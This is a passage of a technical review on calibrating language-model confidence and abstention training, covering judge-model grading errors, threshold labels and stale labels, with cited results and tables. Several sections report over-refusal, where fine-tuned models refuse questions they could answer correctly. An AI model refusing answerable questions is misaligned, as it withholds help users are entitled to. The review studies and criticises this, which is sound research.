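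The team then fine-tuned each model to choose between a "no" token and a "yes" token when given a question and its answer. The confidence was the probability of "yes", not a number that the model wrote. A penalty kept the model's predictions for the answer text close to those of the original model. Without the penalty, the average ECE rose from 10.8% to 29.9%.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods that used no training, and it worked nearly as well as training on 20,000. The gains slowed after about 5,000. EliCal's correctness stage also used 1,000 questions, but with 20 graded answers to each.

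So few examples may suffice partly because much of the task is recognising hard questions. In a control experiment, Kapoor and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the models' answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting models did about as well as small classifiers trained on the original models' activations, but clearly worse than models trained on the real answers.

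To check the judge, some of the paper's authors graded Llama 2 13B's answers in five MMLU subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each automatic method's accuracy estimate was from theirs.

| Marking method | World religions | Philosophy | Anatomy | Chemistry | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference appears in answer | 21.6 | 22.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
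| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

GPT-3.5 was better than string matching on average but worse in anatomy and mathematics, and GPT-4 was far off in philosophy. The table also understates the number of wrong labels, because a judge that wrongly accepts 10 answers and wrongly rejects 10 others gets the overall accuracy exactly right while producing 20 wrong labels.

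Later projects have used judges on a much larger scale. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) collected 347,496 responses to medical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. GPT-5-nano graded the open-ended answers and the individual reasoning steps. To support this practice, the paper cites Kapoor and colleagues, among others, but their check covered a different judge and compared only overall accuracy in five subjects. GPT-5-nano may well be the better judge, but finding out how well it grades legal reasoning would require a new comparison with human grades.

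Training on multiple-choice questions doesn't require a judge. Kapoor and colleagues found that models trained this way also gave useful confidence estimates on open-ended questions, although transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice questions was easier.

### From judge errors to stated confidence

Suppose a judge accepts right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f. If the model has a chance p of answering a certain kind of question correctly, the judge will accept this share of its answers:

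apparent accuracy = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a true accuracy of 0.2 produces an average label of 0.27, and 0.9 produces 0.865. A model that learns these averages will state 27% and 86.5%. The judge's errors compress the scale to between 10% and 95%. They cancel out at p = f/(1 − s + f), which is 67% here. The average label is too high below that point and too low above it.

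Feng and colleagues measured both rates on 384 answers that five question-answering systems had given and human annotators had checked against the facts. Some methods give scores between 0 and 1, so s and f are average scores, and the formula works the same way. The last two columns give the formula's results for true accuracies of 20% and 90%.

| Marking method | s | f | 20% appears as | 90% appears as |
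|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.18 | 0.01 | 4% | 16% |
| Reference appears in answer | 0.72 | 0.06 | 19% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no judge with key | 0.80 | 0.03 | 18% | 72% |
| Five-point judge with key | 0.84 | 0.07 | 22% | 76% |
| FactForm | 0.92 | 0.07 | 24% | 83% |

All five methods err mainly by being too strict, so training on their labels would make a good model underconfident. The sample may exaggerate this strictness because the team stratified it by the dataset's own marks, and stratifying it that way could overrepresent answers missing from the key.

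Greedy decoding changes the effect because it returns the more common right-or-wrong label. The yes-or-no judge in the table accepts more answers than it rejects only when true accuracy exceeds 61%, so the model would write "0%" for a kind of question that it gets right 60% of the time.

The formula describes averages over many questions. On a single question, the judge tends to err on all the samples or on none. If the model always gives the same right answer and the answer key omits it, a judge that follows the key may reject all ten samples, making the sampled accuracy 0 instead of 1.

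### How often judges disagree with people and each other

Some studies report that judge models agree almost perfectly with human markers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared GPT-5 with a human marker on samples of 50 answers per model. The two agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with one right answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several. They agreed every time on ambiguous questions, where they only had to decide whether the model had asked for clarification.

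This result measures something different from the 20% of right answers that Feng and colleagues' yes-or-no judge rejected. Goloburda and colleagues had annotators check the questions beforehand, the models answered in one short sentence, and the human marker followed the same guidelines as the judge. Their result shows that a judge can apply a good key about as well as a person can. Feng and colleagues' annotators marked without the key, so their comparison counts the key's mistakes as well as the judge's.

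A judge can also have a high f even when its agreement with people is high. If a model is right 95% of the time, the judge might agree with a person on 98% of its answers. The 2% on which they disagree could all be wrong answers that the judge accepted, which would mean it accepts two of every five wrong answers. A paper that reports only overall agreement doesn't give enough information to use the formula.

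Human grades aren't a perfect standard either. In Feng and colleagues' study, two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, and a third decided those cases.

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that judge models and word-overlap metrics differed substantially in which answers they marked correct and which confidence methods they ranked best. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04. Using four different judges roughly halved it. Researchers can also make a confidence method look better by choosing how answers are marked. Perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, was among the best three methods in 12.5% of tests when the team averaged over judges, but in 44% when they picked the marking method that favoured it most.

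Random marking errors lower the measured AUROC of every method. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a share e of the marks is flipped at random, the result is:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

If right and wrong answers are equally common and a tenth of the judge's marks are flipped at random, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. Methods still rank in the same order, so they can still be compared. Errors that depend on the answer are worse, because they can favour one method over another.

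Averaging grades from several judges removes only the errors that differ between them. Feng and colleagues point out that judges using the same incomplete answer key tend to reject the same correct answers.

Some judges can also return "cannot judge" instead of a mark. In Feng and colleagues' tests of earlier judges, 79% to 89% of the answers with this label were correct, so dropping such answers from the training data would remove mostly correct ones.

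### Correcting the labels with human marks

If s and f are known, the formula can be turned round:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − f)/(s − f)

People estimate the two rates by grading a sample of answers that the judge has already graded. The share of right answers that the judge accepted estimates s, and the share of wrong answers it accepted estimates f. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points for s and 2 for f. Correcting an apparent accuracy of 27% then gives 20%, give or take about two points.

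A random sample may contain too few wrong answers to estimate f precisely. If the model is right 90% of the time, 400 random answers will include only about 40 wrong ones, and the standard error of f rises to almost five points. Feng and colleagues sampled more efficiently. Of 998 answers, people marked all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with another judge, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. Feng and colleagues then gave those 233 more weight in the averages to account for the unmarked answers.

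The correction works on averages but not on single labels. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, an accepted answer would get a label of 106% and a rejected one a label of −12%. These labels average to the right value, but a model can't state them as confidence. Cutting them off at 0% and 100% brings back some of the bias. It is easier to train on the uncorrected labels and correct the stated confidence afterwards.

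The correction also assumes that s and f are the same for all answers. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and half of each kind are right. The judge accepts 95% of right answers whatever their length. It accepts 5% of short wrong answers but 30% of long wrong ones, perhaps because a long answer is more likely to mention the reference somewhere. A human-marked sample mixing both kinds would give f = 0.175.

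| Answers | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Long | 50% | 62.5% | 58% |

The corrected average is exactly 50%, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. But the model would learn to be more confident in long answers for no good reason. Estimating f separately for short and long answers would solve the problem here, but it would require more human marks. The same problem could arise with style, format or subject, and researchers can correct only for the features they think to check.

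Answer length is a problem in practice, and Santilli, Golinski and colleagues studied it in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, the paper concluded that answer length is an important reason why results vary, and that a judge model is preferable to word overlap. Ielanskyi and colleagues' own results also suggest a length effect. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was among the best three methods in 31% of tests with averaged judges and in 56% with the most favourable marking. Models may write more when they are unsure, which could explain the 31%, but the rise to 56% comes from the choice of marking.

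### Whether 7 out of 10 means 70%

Long answers are rarely entirely right or wrong, so some judges give partial credit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The labels came from GPT-4o, which rated each sentence with the help of Wikipedia pages or search results:

- 0 means completely incorrect.
- 1 to 3 means mostly incorrect, with several key errors.
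- 4 to 6 means a mixture of accurate and inaccurate information.
- 7 to 9 means mostly correct, with minor issues.
- 10 means that every fact checks out.

The prompt for the model being trained describes the score differently, as how certain the model is that the sentence is correct.

On 312 sentences, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' ratings, which had a correlation of 0.91 with each other. GPT-4o therefore orders sentences much as people do, but its ratings could still be consistently too high or too low. A judge that rated every sentence one point too low would have almost the same rank correlation.

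The sentence "Canberra, founded in 1913, is Australia's capital and largest city" makes two right claims and one wrong one, so it might be rated 6 or 7. The chance that the whole sentence is right is zero, as it is for any sentence rated 7 under this rubric. But an average rating of 7 can also come from uncertainty. If a sentence makes a single claim and has a 70% chance of being right, its rating will be 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which averages 7.

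One of Zhang and colleagues' training methods uses a logarithmic reward. In its basic form, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the expected rating, so the best confidence score is about 7 both when an answer is probably right and when it is right except for a detail. A reader can't tell which of the two the model means.

The rating can be read only approximately as the chance that a claim picked at random from the sentence is correct, because the rubric considers how serious the errors are as well as what share of the claims are right. Anyone who needs the chance that a whole sentence is right could label sentences rated 10 as right and all others as wrong, then train on those labels.

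The two meanings nearly coincide for short answers, which usually contain a single fact. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on long answers, using two reinforcement learning methods, and then tested it on TriviaQA. Its ECE was 0.063 with one method and 0.069 with the other, and its AUROC was 0.692 and 0.712 respectively. Reading a score of 7 as 70% was therefore reasonable for these short answers, even though the scores separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

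Brier scores for graded labels are not comparable with those for right-or-wrong outcomes. A model that always gave a confidence of 7 out of 10 would have a perfect Brier score of 0 if every sentence were rated 7, but 0.21 if 70% of sentences were right and the rest wrong.

### Using the same judge for training and testing

When the same judge grades the training answers and the test answers, the test doesn't show the judge's errors. In the earlier example, the model learns to state 27% confidence for answers that are right 20% of the time. The judge also accepts 27% of those answers in the test, so the measured calibration error is zero, while the true error is seven points. A better test judge, with s = 0.98 and f = 0.02, would accept 21% of them, and the measured error would be about six points.

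Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to mark both the training answers and the test answers, and HonestyBench also relies on a single judge. When Hoche and colleagues trained their model for comparing answers, they used Qwen2.5-32B to mark the training answers and Llama 3.1 70B to mark the test answers. Using separate judges prevents one model's biases from affecting both sets of marks, but it does not expose errors that both judges make, such as rejecting a correct answer because it is worded unusually.

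Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o and the original Llama 3 8B as judges for training and GPT-4o for testing, so their results allow a rough check of how much this matters. Both training judges had the same kind of evidence. The table shows a version of ECE for graded labels, first on sentences supplied to the model and then on sentences it wrote itself. "Preference pairs" means training the model to prefer the judge's scores to random ones, and "online rewards" means the judge marked new responses during training.

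| Training method | Training judge | Supplied sentences | Own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs | GPT-4o | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Preference pairs | Llama | 0.098 | 0.078 |
| Online rewards | Llama | 0.025 | 0.082 |

With preference pairs, the model looked better calibrated when GPT-4o judged both training and test, as one would expect from shared errors. But GPT-4o is probably also the more accurate judge, which would have the same effect. With supervised fine-tuning, Llama's labels gave the better result. The fine-tuned model was severely overconfident, so if Llama gave lower ratings, they may have offset some of that. So sharing a judge doesn't guarantee a good score, and we can't tell from these figures how much of any score comes from shared errors.

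Having people grade part of the test set would settle the question. If answers with a stated confidence of 27% are actually correct 20% of the time, grading 300 of them would measure their accuracy with a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is small enough to show the seven-point error clearly.

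## Cutting sampled accuracy into known and unknown

A user may prefer a plain "I don't know" to an answer with a low percentage beside it. Abstention training teaches a model to respond this way by setting a threshold for sampled accuracy. Training questions that reach the threshold keep an answer as their target, and the rest get "I don't know". These labels require the same samples and answer key as graded labels, but they record only whether each question reached the threshold.

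### From one answer to ten

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asks the model each training question once and checks its answer against the reference answer. The main version then trains the model on the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Because "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer in the training data, it can only describe the question, not the answer. A variant replaces the answers to uncertain questions with a refusal.

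Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sample ten answers to each question and treat the question as known if at least one answer is right. Their threshold version trains the model to give one of its own correct answers to known questions and an apology to the rest. A graded version uses the same threshold but puts the sampled accuracy in front of each known answer, as a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that". A third version, Multisample, makes a training example from each of the ten samples, replacing wrong answers with a refusal.

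Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also take ten samples. They try every threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 and mostly use 1.0, which requires all ten answers to be right.

The question about Australia's capital, with three correct answers in ten and Sydney as the single answer, gets a different target from each design:

| Design | When a question is known | Training target |
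|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | The single answer is right | "Canberra. I am unsure." |
| R-Tuning, replacement variant | The single answer is right | Refusal |
| Alignment for Honesty, threshold | At least 1 of 10 is right | "Canberra" |
| Alignment for Honesty, graded | At least 1 of 10 is right | "Canberra", with 30% confidence |
| Alignment for Honesty, Multisample | Decided for each sample | Three times "Canberra", seven refusals |
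| Cheng and colleagues | All 10 are right | Refusal |

R-Tuning also has a version that needs no answer key to sort the questions. It measures how varied the model's ten answers to each question are and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This version ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the standard version did in 8 of 12 tests, including all six on ParaRel. But like other methods that label by agreement, it would label a question "sure" if the model kept repeating the same mistake.

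### Noise around the threshold

A question with a true accuracy of 40% should count as unknown at a threshold of 0.5. With one sample, it gets the label "known" 40% of the time. With ten samples, it still does 37% of the time, partly because exactly five right answers are enough. With 100 samples, the chance is about 3%. The table gives the chance of a "known" label under different rules.

| True accuracy | 1 sample, right | At least 1 of 10 right | At least 5 of 10 right | All 10 right |
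|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 37% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 83% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The strictest and loosest rules also make many borderline errors, but at different accuracy levels. If all ten answers must be right, a question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of being labeled unknown.

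Training averages out some of this noise, since greedy decoding follows the majority label among questions that the model can't tell apart. If those questions all have the same true accuracy, the model switches from refusing to answering when that accuracy reaches about 7% if the rule requires one right answer in ten, 45% if it requires five, and 93% if it requires all ten. For Multisample, the switch happens at 50%, because the share of refusals in the data equals the share of wrong samples.

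Greedy decoding could also produce a refusal when refusing has less than half of the probability, because refusals tend to start with the same words while the model's answers may be split among several candidates. If the model gives 40% to refusing, 35% to Sydney and 25% to Canberra, it refuses, even though answering has 60% of the probability. None of these papers tests this, but it would make fine-tuned models more cautious than their labels.

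### What the two classes leave out

At a threshold of 0.5, questions with accuracies of 0.45 and 0.05 are both labeled unknown. If the model refuses 100 questions at 0.45, it avoids 55 wrong answers and loses 45 right ones, whereas at 0.05 it avoids 95 and loses 5. Questions at 0.45 and 0.55 get opposite labels, although the model is almost equally reliable on both.

Whether to refuse depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. Answering a question with accuracy p is then worth:

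expected value of answering = p − c(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). The best threshold is 0.5 if a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, 0.9 if it is nine times as bad, and 0.2 if it is a quarter as bad. A known/unknown label fixes the threshold before training. A user who considers a mistake half as bad as a right answer is good has a best threshold of 1/3, and would want the 0.45 question answered and the 0.05 question refused, but a model trained at 0.5 has learned to refuse both. If the model gave a graded confidence, the user could move the threshold.

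Yang and colleagues give good evidence that the discarded detail also helps with refusals. They trained Llama 2 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had answered correctly and half incorrectly, and tested it on new questions. "Failed questions" in the table are those the model got wrong before training and still didn't get right afterwards.

| Version | Failed questions refused | Originally right questions refused | Accuracy |
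|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt allowing refusal, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Threshold only | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Threshold and percentages | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Threshold and phrases | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The threshold-only and phrase versions have refusals as the target for the same training questions. Adding a phrase to the known answers still raised the refusal rate by 11 points on questions the model originally got wrong, and by less than one point on those it originally got right. The accuracy figures are inflated because they also count replies that express doubt but contain the right answer.

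The difference was larger on 1,000 questions about who wrote certain scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not have known. The threshold-only model refused 34% of them and the phrase version 80%. On 1,000 easy questions, the phrase version refused 3.6% and the threshold-only model 8.0%. Without grades, a question the model gets right once in ten tries is labeled the same as one it always gets right, which probably makes the boundary between known and unknown harder to learn.

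### Moving the threshold

Yang and colleagues found that raising the threshold above 0.1 made the model refuse more of the questions it had failed, but also more of those it had originally answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2 7B. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the share of right answers fell and the share of refusals that counted as correct rose. Their overall score, the sum of these shares, kept rising, and they concluded that a high threshold makes a model more truthful.

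The score favours high thresholds because refusing a question counts as correct whenever the question is labelled unknown. At a threshold of 1.0, a model gets full credit for refusing a question it answers correctly nine times in ten. If the threshold were so high that every question counted as unknown, a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Cheng and colleagues also let the user choose the threshold. They combined the datasets for all ten thresholds and put a number in front of each question to show its threshold. A question answered correctly in four of ten samples is then paired with an answer at thresholds up to 0.4 and with a refusal above that, so the combined data preserve its sampled accuracy. A single trained model could refuse more or fewer questions depending on the number in the prompt, and at every threshold it scored higher overall than a model trained for that threshold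 alone.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

The main side effect of abstention training is over-refusal, where a model refuses questions that it could have answered correctly. With a threshold of 1.0, Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 7B divided the TriviaQA test questions as follows:

| Share of all test questions | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Known (all ten samples right) | 25.8% | 19.2% |
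| Unknown | 8.8% | 46.2% |

The model refused 84% of the unknown questions, and 83% of the answers it gave were right. But it also refused 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before training.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite this experiment as showing that accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The starting figures are the shares of test questions that the original model answered correctly ten times out of ten, so they understate its accuracy, because it sometimes got other questions right too. When Zhu and colleagues tested the same model themselves, its accuracy before training was 54.0% on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions. Accuracy therefore probably fell by about 25 and 13 points, more than they cite.

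The strict threshold must cause some of these wrong refusals. Many questions with a true accuracy of 90% or 95% were labeled unknown in training, so the model learned to refuse similar questions, including test questions that happened to get ten right answers. Model size also mattered. Llama 2 70B refused 10.8% of all test questions despite knowing the answers, compared with 19.2% for the 7B model, even though the 70B model knew more of the answers. For the 70B model, Cheng and colleagues didn't use the saved version with the lowest validation loss, because it wrongly refused many known questions.

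Training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced the problem. The pairs ranked a right answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. The training raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly from 28.6% to 39.3%. On Natural Questions, right answers also increased, but correct refusals fell by more.

Other training may add to the loss of correct answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both unknown questions and harmful requests. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct factual answers, while teaching them second preserved both.

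### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues propose two causes of over-refusal. One is that fine-tuning changes what the model knows while the labels stay fixed. The other, which they call static conflict, is that two questions the model represents almost identically can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Training then pushes the model to answer one and refuse the other, and it may end up refusing both.

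To measure static conflict, they take the model's last-layer representation of each question. For each question labeled "I don't know", they find the most similar question that kept its answer. The conflict rate is the share of "I don't know" questions whose similarity to that match exceeds a cutoff. With a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.97, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction, they found substantial conflict across several models and datasets.

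Their remedy also uses certainty, which for open-ended questions is the average similarity between ten sampled answers. They keep the questions above the accuracy threshold with the most certain answers and the questions below it with the least certain answers, and drop the rest. This reduced the conflict rate considerably on MMLU and less on TriviaQA.

The justification given for the method is that certainty changes smoothly with the model's internal representation, while correctness can jump. The mathematics doesn't support this contrast, because the probability of the correct token is also a smooth function of the representation, and the derivation of the method includes its gradient. A simpler explanation is that the answer key contains information the model lacks. A model may be equally sure about the capitals of two countries and be wrong about only one. Requiring low certainty for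 refusals removes such cases from the data. It also removes confident mistakes, so a model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would get no example training it to refuse that question.

Adding certainty, without any correction for changing knowledge, reduced over-refusal on trivia but not in general. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B's right answers rose from 41.3% to 45.2% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from 18.3% to 20.5%. Llama 3 8B's right answers rose by 3.7 points and its wrong answers by 4.8. On MMLU, however, Llama 3's refusals rose from about 15% to 27%.

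Conflicting labels alone don't explain why the errors lean towards refusal, because the majority label could just as well be an answer. Zhu and colleagues' training data contained four refusals for every answer. Llama 3's sampled accuracy was below 0.5 on about half of the TriviaQA training questions, so this mix greatly overrepresents refusals. A kind of question labeled known 80% of the time would appear in the training data with about as many refusals as answers. Yang and colleagues balanced their data to avoid this, and a more even mix might have reduced over-refusal in Zhu and colleagues' experiments without any measure of certainty.

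Dropping the conflicting examples may not be the best remedy either. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that putting them in separate training batches worked better than deleting them. On a mixed set of training tasks that didn't focus on refusals, separating them raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 82.3% to 85.1%.

### The price of fewer wrong answers

Some of the right answers lost to abstention training may be unavoidable. If a model gets a kind of question right 40% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it can avoid the errors only by giving up the right answers too. We can check how much of the loss this explains using Zhu and colleagues' results for an ordinary accuracy threshold, where right and wrong answers are shares of all questions.

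| Model and questions | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Accuracy when answering, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 54.0% → 41.3% | 46.0% → 18.3% | 54% → 69% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 29.3% → 16.2% | 70.7% → 27.6% | 29% → 37% |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 66.8% → 45.4% | 33.2% → 13.2% | 67% → 77% |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 40.3% → 17.2% | 59.7% → 25.6% | 40% → 40% |

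The reply works well for Llama 2 on TriviaQA, where training avoided 2.2 wrong answers for every right answer lost. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For Llama 3 on the same questions, training lost slightly more right answers than it avoided wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do at least slightly more harm than a right answer does good.

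This reply fails for Llama 3 on Natural Questions, which was not in the training data. The model refused more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest didn't change, so refusing at random would have done just as well. The reply also doesn't justify most of the refusals on questions that Cheng and colleagues' model had answered correctly ten times in a row, unless mistakes are extremely harmful.

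Zhu and colleagues designed a score that is zero for random refusal:

score = right after − wrong after × (right before / wrong before)

This is a useful baseline, but the ratio in brackets also sets the penalty for a mistake. The ratio is 2.0 for Llama 3 on TriviaQA and 0.4 for Llama 2 on Natural Questions. The score therefore penalises mistakes more heavily when the original model was more accurate, regardless of how much a mistake would harm the user.

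### The threshold in recent work

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning to train refusals in models that read retrieved documents, partly because so many others had adopted it. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reconsiders the threshold. It samples five answers to each question and adds a special "I don't know" token after the reference answer only if all five are wrong. Each example's training weight rises with the number of right answers, from one-sixth for none to full weight for five.

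The token comes after the answer, so the model can take its answer into account and the user can still read it. This worked better than replacing the answer with the token. However, adding the token lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy over three datasets from 39.2% to 37.0%.

On HaluEval, a question set for studying invented answers, R-Tuning marked 50.2% of the model's correct answers as "I don't know". The five-sample rule with equal weights reduced this to 22.3%, and graded weights reduced it to 11.4%. Part of the second improvement may come from a lower effective threshold. With equal weights, "I don't know" is the majority label for similar questions whose true accuracy is below about 13%. Graded weights lower that cutoff to about 7% because they give refusal examples the least weight.

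The lower threshold also leaves more mistakes unmarked. The paper's published rates imply these shares of all HaluEval answers:

| Method | Right, unmarked | Right, marked | Wrong, marked | Wrong, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 15% | 15% | 62% | 7% |
| Five samples, graded weights | 26% | 3% | 40% | 31% |

The newer method gives more unmarked answers, both right (up 11 points) and wrong (up 23 points). If users treat marked answers as refusals, it is better only when the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. It scores far higher on the paper's main measure (11.3 versus 2.7), but that measure gives unmarked mistakes no credit and no further penalty.

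## Labels that go stale as fine-tuning changes the model

A confidence label describes the model that gave the sampled answers, but fine-tuning on that label changes the model slightly, and the label becomes stale if it no longer fits. The accuracy of Cacioli's Gemma on new trivia questions fell from 57% to 50% during fine-tuning, and training on wrong answers also lowered the accuracy of some of Hager and colleagues' models. After a drop from 57% to 50%, a model that had learned its labels perfectly would state an average confidence of 57%, seven points too high. If training raises accuracy instead, the old labels leave the model underconfident, and known/unknown labels make it refuse questions it could now answer.

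Average accuracy can hide much of the damage. Let p₀ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly before training and p₁ its chance afterwards. A model that states p₀ has a higher expected Brier score than one that states p₁:

added Brier score = average of (p₀ − p₁)² = (average change)² + variance of the changes

If accuracy falls by seven percentage points on every question, the stale labels add only about 0.005 to the mean squared error of the model's stated confidence. If accuracy rises by 30 points on half the questions and falls by 30 on the other half, average accuracy stays the same but the stale labels add 0.09.

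### Labels for questions and labels for answers

Sampled accuracy, agreement and known/unknown labels describe how often one particular model gives an answer, so they can become false when fine-tuning changes that model. A right-or-wrong label stays true, because "Canberra" is the correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" whichever model gives it. Right-or-wrong labels can still cause a milder problem. A model trained on them learns what share of similar-looking answers are right, and that share falls if the fine-tuned model starts making mistakes that resemble its old correct answers.

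This distinction may explain why the predicted overconfidence didn't appear in Cacioli's unfiltered run. The labels averaged roughly 55%, but the fine-tuned Gemma's stated confidence averaged about 50%, almost exactly its new accuracy, because its errors at 5% and 95% cancelled out. Most labels were either 5% or 95% and were paired with the model's most common answer, so they worked much like right-or-wrong labels. Gemma also wrote its answer before its confidence, which may have let it recognise some of its new mistakes. With only one training run, the match could also be a coincidence.

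The same run raised accuracy on MMLU from 54.2% to 77.4%, counting only responses that the scoring program could read. Changes in answer format may account for much of that rise. Whatever the cause, accuracy rose on MMLU and fell on the other set, so lowering every label by seven points would not have corrected the labels for both.

### How learning new facts affects old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how fine-tuning changes what a model can recall. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" For each question, they wrote ten different prompts and drew one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, then sorted the questions into four groups:

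- Highly known: every greedy answer is right.
- Maybe known: some greedy answers are right.
- Weakly known: no greedy answer is right, but some sampled answers are.
- Unknown: no answer is right.

They then fine-tuned the model on the reference answers to one group at a time and tested it on different questions. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and accuracy after 50 passes.

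| Training questions | Accuracy on highly known questions | Accuracy on maybe known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known questions wrong, so a label of 100% for those questions would have become 44 points too high. Confidence fine-tuning usually takes only two or three passes, so the results from early stopping are a better guide. Even with early stopping, accuracy on the maybe known questions ranged from 52.9% to 69.9%, depending on which questions the model was trained on. Those questions are in the middle of the scale, where the model can learn the most from graded labels.

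Accuracy also fell on unrelated questions. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear relation between accuracy and the share of the training set that the model had learned. Learning a whole training set of unknown facts was associated with a loss of 8.3 points on questions of the same types and 3.0 points on types absent from training, while learning a whole set of known facts was associated with gains of 7.3 and 3.2 points. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the possible reason that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

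These results matter most for methods that train on reference answers, as the main version of R-Tuning does. Training a model on its own answers introduces fewer new facts, though it may still make the model more likely to repeat its mistakes. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* trains on reference answers with less weight on unfamiliar ones. This should reduce the harm, but the labels still come entirely from the original model.

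Replacing answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know" also helps. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, ordinary fine-tuning gave 43.0% accuracy at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes. With the replacement, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% at both points. But the model answered slightly fewer questions after the longer training, so correct answers fell from 36.3% to 34.4% of all questions.

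### Rehearsal training

Zhu and colleagues tried to predict which "I don't know" labels would go stale and remove them before the main training. Their full method, CRaFT, combines this step with the certainty filter described earlier. The step works as follows:

1. Measure the original model's accuracy on every training question. For MMLU this is the probability of the correct option's letter, and for TriviaQA it is sampled accuracy over ten answers.
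2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and with high certainty. Zhu and colleagues call this rehearsal training.
3. Measure the copy's accuracy on all the questions and subtract the original model's accuracy.
4. Among questions whose original accuracy was below 0.5, drop those whose accuracy rose. Use the rest as possible "I don't know" examples for training the original model.

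The rehearsal questions contain little that is new to the model, so any improvement elsewhere should come from better use of what it already knows. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, accuracy rose on 69% of the 5,175 questions where it started below 0.5.

That figure is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. It counts any rise in probability, even from 0.20 to 0.21, and doesn't show how many questions crossed the threshold. The published counts also imply that accuracy rose on only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above. A model that became less certain would show the same pattern, because probability would move from its most likely option to the others.

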